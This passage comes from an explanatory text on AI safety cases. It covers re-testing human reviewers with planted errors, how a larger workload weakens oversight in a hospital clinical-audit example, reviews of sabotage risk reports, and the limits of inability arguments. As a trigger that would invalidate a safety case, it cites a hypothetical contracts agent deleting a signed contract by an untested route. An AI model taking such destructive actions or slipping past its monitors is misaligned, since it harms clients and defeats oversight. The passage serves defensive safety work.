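| The kind of contract | Draw a new random sample and plant new errors |
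| The number of edits per reviewer | Measure the catch rate at the new workload |
| The reviewers | Test the new people with planted errors |

Changes in workload are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. Suppose a hospital uses Sonnet 5 for 200 clinical audits a day and sends 29.6% of them, about 59, to clinicians. If the clinicians have ten hours in total, they can spend about ten minutes on each review. If the hospital doubles the number of audits without adding staff, they have about five minutes per review. The agent is as accurate as before, but nobody knows whether the clinicians still get more than 67.7% of the referred cases right.

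Models change so often that developers have to revisit their safety cases every few months. Bowman and colleagues published their report in October 2025, based mostly on evidence up to 20 August. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic's argument that the report's conclusion also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope. Anthropic published its Opus 4.6 report the following February and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

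Another problem with an inability argument like DeepMind's, as Barrett and colleagues point out, is that developers are working to improve some of the abilities a model must lack for the argument to hold, such as awareness of its situation. They therefore want a safety case to state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it. For the contracts agent, that might be one deletion of a signed contract by a route that testers had not tried, or a month in which reviewers miss more than 20% of the planted errors.
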